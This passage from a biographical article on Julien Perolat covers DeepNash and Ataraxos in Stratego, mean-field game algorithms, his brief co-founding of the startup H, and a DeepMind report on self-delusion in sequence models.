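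The convergence proof assumes exact calculations, so it does not cover DeepNash, which estimates values from sampled games, represents its policy with a neural network and stops each round after a fixed number of steps. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but their evidence is empirical, mainly how well it plays. They could not measure its exploitability in Stratego.

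### Results against programs and people

DeepNash won at least 97.1% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs, and about 98.8% of all 4,860 games. It won all 30 games against Probe, which had won the computer world championship three times. These opponents were weak, because earlier programs had barely reached the level of a human amateur.

The matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, are better evidence. Over two weeks in April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches (84%). This put it third in both the 2022 ranking and the all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002. Fifty matches is a small sample for a game with so much chance. If the matches were independent, the result is compatible with a true win rate of about 71% to 92% against the same opposition. The result supports the paper's claim of human expert level, but it doesn't show that DeepNash could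 beat the best players.

In one of these matches, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 while its opponent still had every piece ranked 7 or above. But DeepNash had located the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s, and its own strong pieces were still hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), describes this as sacrificing pieces to locate the opponent's. The scientific paper says only that DeepNash was behind in pieces and ahead in information, and that words such as "deception" reflect how a human observer might naturally interpret the play.

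Another match gives clearer evidence that DeepNash valued keeping its pieces' identities hidden. It could have captured a 6 with its 9 but assigned that move zero probability, likely because the capture would have revealed the 9. In a third match, it exploited its opponent's uncertainty by chasing an 8 with a hidden Scout, a weak piece, as if the Scout were its 10. The opponent brought up the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout.

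### Stronger programs and simpler methods

DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with four draws and one loss. Counting draws as half, Ataraxos scored 85%, close to DeepNash's 84% on Gravon but against a much stronger opponent. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which did not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

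Ataraxos does search, despite the size of the game. A separate network, trained on self-play games, samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, so Ataraxos doesn't have to list every possible one. It then plays out each candidate move from these samples, up to 40 moves ahead, and uses the results to make one more learning update for the current decision only. Against Niemeijer, this took about 1.26 seconds per move.

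Ataraxos also trained for only a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and with 1/30 as many games. A fast simulator explains part of the saving, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game, since it needed fewer of them.

Even so, Ataraxos keeps the central idea of Perolat's 2020 paper, which is to stabilise self-play by penalising departures from a reference policy. R-NaD removes the bias this penalty introduces by replacing the reference after each round. Ataraxos keeps a fixed, random reference for its moves and gradually weakens the penalty while making smaller updates. This approach comes from magnetic mirror descent, a 2023 algorithm by Sokota and others. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists that algorithm among several that Perolat's paper inspired.

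Their own study is less favourable to R-NaD. They examine whether special game-theoretic algorithms are necessary or ordinary policy-gradient methods would do. These methods adjust a policy directly to make rewarding actions more likely, and the best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Researchers had often used PPO as a weak baseline, but usually with less randomness-preserving regularisation than such games seem to need.

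Rudolph and colleagues ran seven algorithms on five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have millions of distinct decision situations but are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, R-NaD sometimes matched PPO and two similar methods but typically did worse. Policy-space response oracles, which Perolat had also worked on, did worse still.

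The result is a good reason to try PPO first on a new game, but it doesn't settle how R-NaD performs at DeepNash's scale. Each run lasted only 10 million steps, and the algorithms were still improving when it ended. Four of the five games are similar to one another. R-NaD might also need settings outside the range the team searched. Sokota co-authored both this study and the rival algorithm, although the team published its code and all its tuning results so that others could check for bias.

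Other work also favours simpler methods. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can reach a regularised equilibrium by self-play in two-player zero-sum games of imperfect information. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which need not be the last. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

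### Games with very large populations

While working on Stratego, Perolat also studied games with too many players to model individually, such as a crowd leaving a building. A mean-field game replaces the individuals with a distribution μ, the share of the population in each state at each time. All players are alike, and each is too small to affect μ alone. A player's reward depends on its state, its action, and μ. A policy is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to the distribution that arises when everyone follows it.

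Members of the same group had earlier combined fictitious play with reinforcement learning to solve mean-field games with millions of states. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) replaced fictitious play with online mirror descent, which computes no best responses and stores no averages. Perolat, Sarah Perrin and Romuald Élie contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors were Mathieu Laurière, Georgios Piliouras, Matthieu Geist, Tuyls and Perolat's former supervisor, Olivier Pietquin, by then at Google Research.

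Online mirror descent begins with a total of zero for every action in every state at every time, and then repeats these steps:

1. Work forwards in time to find the distribution μ that results if everyone follows the current policy.
2. Work backwards from the end to find Q, the total future reward from each action, given μ and the current policy.
3. Add αQ to the running totals, where α is the learning rate.
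4. Set the new policy by giving each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its total.

In continuous time, this is the same replicator dynamics that goes round in circles in matching pennies. It converges here because of an extra assumption known as monotonicity. In the simplest case, where the effect of the crowd is a separate part r̃ of the reward, the assumption is that for any two distributions μ and μ′,

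Σₓ (μ(x) − μ′(x)) (r̃(x, μ) − r̃(x, μ′)) ≤ 0

where the sum runs over all states x. Roughly, a place becomes less attractive as more people go there. Perolat and colleagues show that the distance to equilibrium changes at a rate that is the sum of two terms, neither of which can be positive. One measures how much worse the current policy does than the equilibrium policy against the equilibrium crowd. The other comes from the aversion to crowding. In matching pennies the corresponding terms are both zero, so the distance never changes. In a game where the inequality is strict, crowd aversion keeps pushing the population towards a unique equilibrium, without any need to alter the rewards as R-NaD does.

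One experiment simulated the evacuation of a 20-storey building. Each floor was a 200-by-200 grid with staircases at two opposite corners, and agents earned rewards for reaching the ground floor and for avoiding crowded squares. Over 10,000 time steps, this gives 8 billion states. The agents spread out instead of all taking the shortest path. Online mirror descent approached equilibrium faster than two versions of fictitious play.

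In the largest example, a crowd on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares followed a point of interest. Every 200 steps the point moved in one of four random directions, five times in all. Agents had to respond to whichever sequence of moves occurred, so the algorithm needed a separate plan for each. Multiplying the 1,365 possible histories of the point's movements, including partial ones, by a million squares and 200 time steps gives 273 billion states.

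Online mirror descent needed 5 terabytes of memory for this example, and fictitious play would have needed 10. The team compared the two algorithms on smaller versions of the problem, so the evidence that online mirror descent converges faster comes from those and from the other experiments. The method also requires full knowledge of the game's rules and a stored value for every state and action. The team left learning from experience with neural networks to future work. Their convergence proof gives no rate and covers continuous time, whereas the program takes discrete steps. For fictitious play, they proved that exploitability falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the learning time.

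## Leaving DeepMind for H, and the public record on AI risk

Within eighteen months of the DeepNash paper, two of its three lead authors, Perolat and Tuyls, had left DeepMind to start a company. It is unclear exactly when Perolat left, and the first press reports did not mention him. In January 2024, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Tuyls and another DeepMind scientist, Laurent Sifre, had given notice and were talking to investors about raising more than €200 million for a Paris company then known as Holistic (*Google DeepMind scientists in talks to leave and form AI startup*, 2024).

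### The founding of H

Bloomberg later reported, in *DeepMind Alumni Raise $200 Million Round for Holistic AI*, that the company was valued at $370 million. Investors had agreed to buy $80 million in shares and to lend $120 million as convertible debt, which can later turn into shares. The loan was mainly for computing power.

The company announced its new name, H, and a first funding round of $220 million on 21 May 2024. The investors included Amazon, Samsung, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and French billionaire Bernard Arnault, according to Advisor Perspectives (2024). The chief executive, Charles Kantor, had studied computational mathematics at Stanford. The other four founders came from DeepMind. Silicon Canals lists Perolat as Chief Multi-Agent Officer, Tuyls as head of research and operations, and Sifre as head of technology. The fourth, Daan Wierstra, was to join soon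 as chief scientist.

H used the word "agent" more narrowly than Perolat's papers do, to mean software that breaks a task into steps and carries them out instead of answering one prompt at a time. Such tasks include browsing the web and operating the apps on a screen. According to The Decoder, H's models were meant to do these tasks without special training for each app.

"Multi-agent" meant several such systems that interact and learn from one another. H pitched this to investors as a way "beyond" existing language models, towards AI that can plan and remember. Carl Fritjofsson of the venture firm Creandum, which had invested in H, described the approach in more detail in *Backing H Company* (2024). Developers would train specialised models in particular environments, sometimes games, and the models would then collaborate and learn from each other. Fritjofsson expected this to improve their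 memory and reasoning and to reduce hallucinations (false statements), but he offered no evidence.

The multi-agent approach had little support outside games. Developers had so far used it mostly in video games, according to Advisor Perspectives. Perolat's own results came from games and simulations with exact rules and a numerical reward, which office work rarely has.

### The split

On 23 August 2024, three months after the launch, H announced on LinkedIn that Perolat, Tuyls and Wierstra were leaving. It cited "operational differences" and said that everyone involved agreed the decision would give the company its best chance of success. Tuyls told the news site The Information that the founders had "operational and business disagreements".

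Perolat is not quoted in The Decoder's report, in Bloomberg's *Billionaire-Backed French AI Startup H Loses Most Co-Founders Months After Forming* (2024) or in *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H just three months after raising $220m seed* by Leprince-Ringuet (2024). Neither H nor Tuyls explained what the disagreements were about.

H had about 40 engineers and researchers at the time but had not released a product by which to judge Perolat's work there. Kantor and Sifre stayed. Philippe Botteri, a partner at the investor Accel, told Bloomberg that the company's plans had not changed. When Fortune (2024) asked about the departures that November, Kantor replied, "This is the past." A former executive of the data company Palantir now runs H, according to H Company's website.

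### Perolat's present position

Perolat's last documented position was at H, which he left in August 2024. As of December 2026, no record of a later job had appeared under either spelling of his name. An undated entry in NeuronFeed's startup directory, *Julien Perolat*, still lists him as a co-founder of H and a former Staff Research Scientist at DeepMind.

His publications don't settle the question either. The newest of the 25 papers that ML Anthology lists is from 2023, but the list is incomplete and omits even the DeepNash paper in *Science*, so he may have published since.

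Tuyls's later career is better documented. He worked at Meta and in 2025 joined the Belgian research centre imec as its chief technology officer for AI. Nothing indicates that Perolat followed him to either.

### *Shaking the foundations* (2021)

*Shaking the foundations*, an October 2021 DeepMind technical report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, is the closest of Perolat's known papers to AI safety. The first five authors belonged to DeepMind's Safety Analysis team. Perolat, listed tenth of 19, was not on that team, and neither was Bilal Piot, his co-author from Lille.

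The report is about sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are the best-known example. Developers could build an agent from recordings of an expert alone, by training a sequence model to predict what the expert will do next and then carrying out its predictions. This would avoid the expense of training the agent to maximise a reward, but Ortega and colleagues show that it can fail when the expert had information that the model lacks.

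Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one, and the model learns from records of the expert's choices and what was in the box. The trouble starts when the model has to choose:

1. While the model is only watching, it sees the expert open box 1. It correctly infers that the prize is there, because in the records the expert is never wrong.
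2. Now the model chooses for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 50% and picks one at random, say box 1.
3. The model adds this choice to its history and treats it like one of the expert's.
4. It therefore predicts a prize in box 1 with certainty. The true probability is still 50%, and the model would have been just as certain about box 2.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden common cause that determines both which box the expert opens and what the expert finds. When the model chooses at random, the location doesn't influence the choice, so the choice contains no information about the location.

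The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causality, an intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation for an action a that is an intervention is do(a). Let θ be the hidden fact and o what the model observes after acting. The two ways of updating the probability of θ are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

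P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acts, but not when the model does. Without it, the model still learns from what it finds in the box, but not from the choice itself.

If the model can see θ, both formulas give the same predictions and the problem disappears. The correction also depends on knowing what causes what. For example, if someone put the prize in whichever box the agent had chosen, the choice would be excellent evidence of where the prize was.

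### How the error builds up

In a second example, an agent picks one of five slot-machine arms in each of many rounds. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the agent's first pull is arm 3. With these figures, the probability it should then give to arm 3 being the best works out as follows:

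| Result of the pull | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before pulling | 20% | 20% |
| Arm 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |
| Arm 3 pays out | 82% | 43% |

In the middle column, the agent becomes more confident in arm 3 even when it gives no reward. Choosing arm 3 counts six to one in its favour over any other arm, because the expert prefers the best arm that strongly. A failure counts only three to one against it. Every pull therefore makes arm 3 look better, whatever the result, so the agent tends to keep choosing it.

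Ortega and colleagues reported three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when it treated its choices as evidence. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms early and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs.

The case for the correction rests on the mathematics, and these runs are more illustration than evidence. They are also more uniform than the stated settings should produce. In one, the agent chooses the same arm eighteen times in a row. Even an agent certain of the best arm would imitate the expert and choose it only 60% of the time, so the chance of such a streak is about one in 10,000.

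The corrected agent follows a well-known method, Thompson sampling. It guesses θ at random according to its current probabilities, then acts as the expert would if the guess were true. Wrong guesses become rarer as results come in.

### The proposed training method

Real sequence models are neural networks, and nobody can simply delete a factor from their calculations. Ortega and colleagues propose training the network so that it learns the corrected probabilities directly. Each training episode works like this:

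1. Draw a task at random and reveal the hidden fact θ to the expert but not to the agent.
2. Have the agent give a probability to each action the expert might take, then draw its own action from those probabilities and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at this point. The agent's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. This is "counterfactual teaching", because the expert's action never actually happens.
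4. Show the agent the result of its own action, and score its prediction of that result in the same way. This is "factual teaching".
5. Discard the expert's answer and continue from the agent's own action.

The method works because the agent chooses without knowing θ. Its past actions carry no information about θ beyond what it has already observed, so a network that treats them as further evidence about θ makes worse predictions, which raises its loss. With enough training and a flexible enough network, the agent learns to imitate the expert while treating its own past actions as interventions.

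The main drawback is that an expert who knows the hidden fact has to be available throughout training. Often there are only recordings, as in the batch setting of Perolat's thesis, although there the players could see the full state. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because θ may have been different in that one. Even a data set with every possible sequence would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues left the problem open, saying only that a solution needs assumptions about what the hidden causes might be.

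### What this means for language models

In a conversation with a chatbot, the model's words are its actions and the user's words are observations. The report opens with an imagined chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A user corrects it twice, saying the menu has tacos, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the model treating its own earlier sentences as evidence. They also warn that retraining a model on text that includes its own output will reinforce its errors.

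They did not test how often this happens in real language models, and they expect the effect to be negligible in many areas. If the user's messages make the hidden facts clear, the model's own words add little. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues took up the argument in a later safety paper, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), which gives self-delusion as one of two structural reasons why predictive models can fail as agents. They argue that a model that predicts a capable expert well is usually not a comparably capable agent.

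### Statements on AI risk

*Shaking the foundations* is relevant to safety because it describes how a system can become certain of something false through its own behaviour. But its stated purpose is to explain this error and make sequence models usable for control, and it takes no position on the dangers of advanced AI. Perolat is listed in the middle of its 19 authors, which does not show what he contributed or what he thinks about AI risk.

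No statement by Perolat on AI risk or governance has been found. None of the 25 titles on ML Anthology's list is about either subject. The closest, such as *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (2020) and the commons study, are about cooperation and conflict between agents. He may have expressed a view in a talk or an interview, or by signing an open letter.

At H's launch, Kantor spoke of "paving the way towards full-AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which Advisor Perspectives describes as a superhuman AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. Perolat helped to found a company with that aim, but this does not show how dangerous he thinks such a system would be or how he thinks governments should regulate it.
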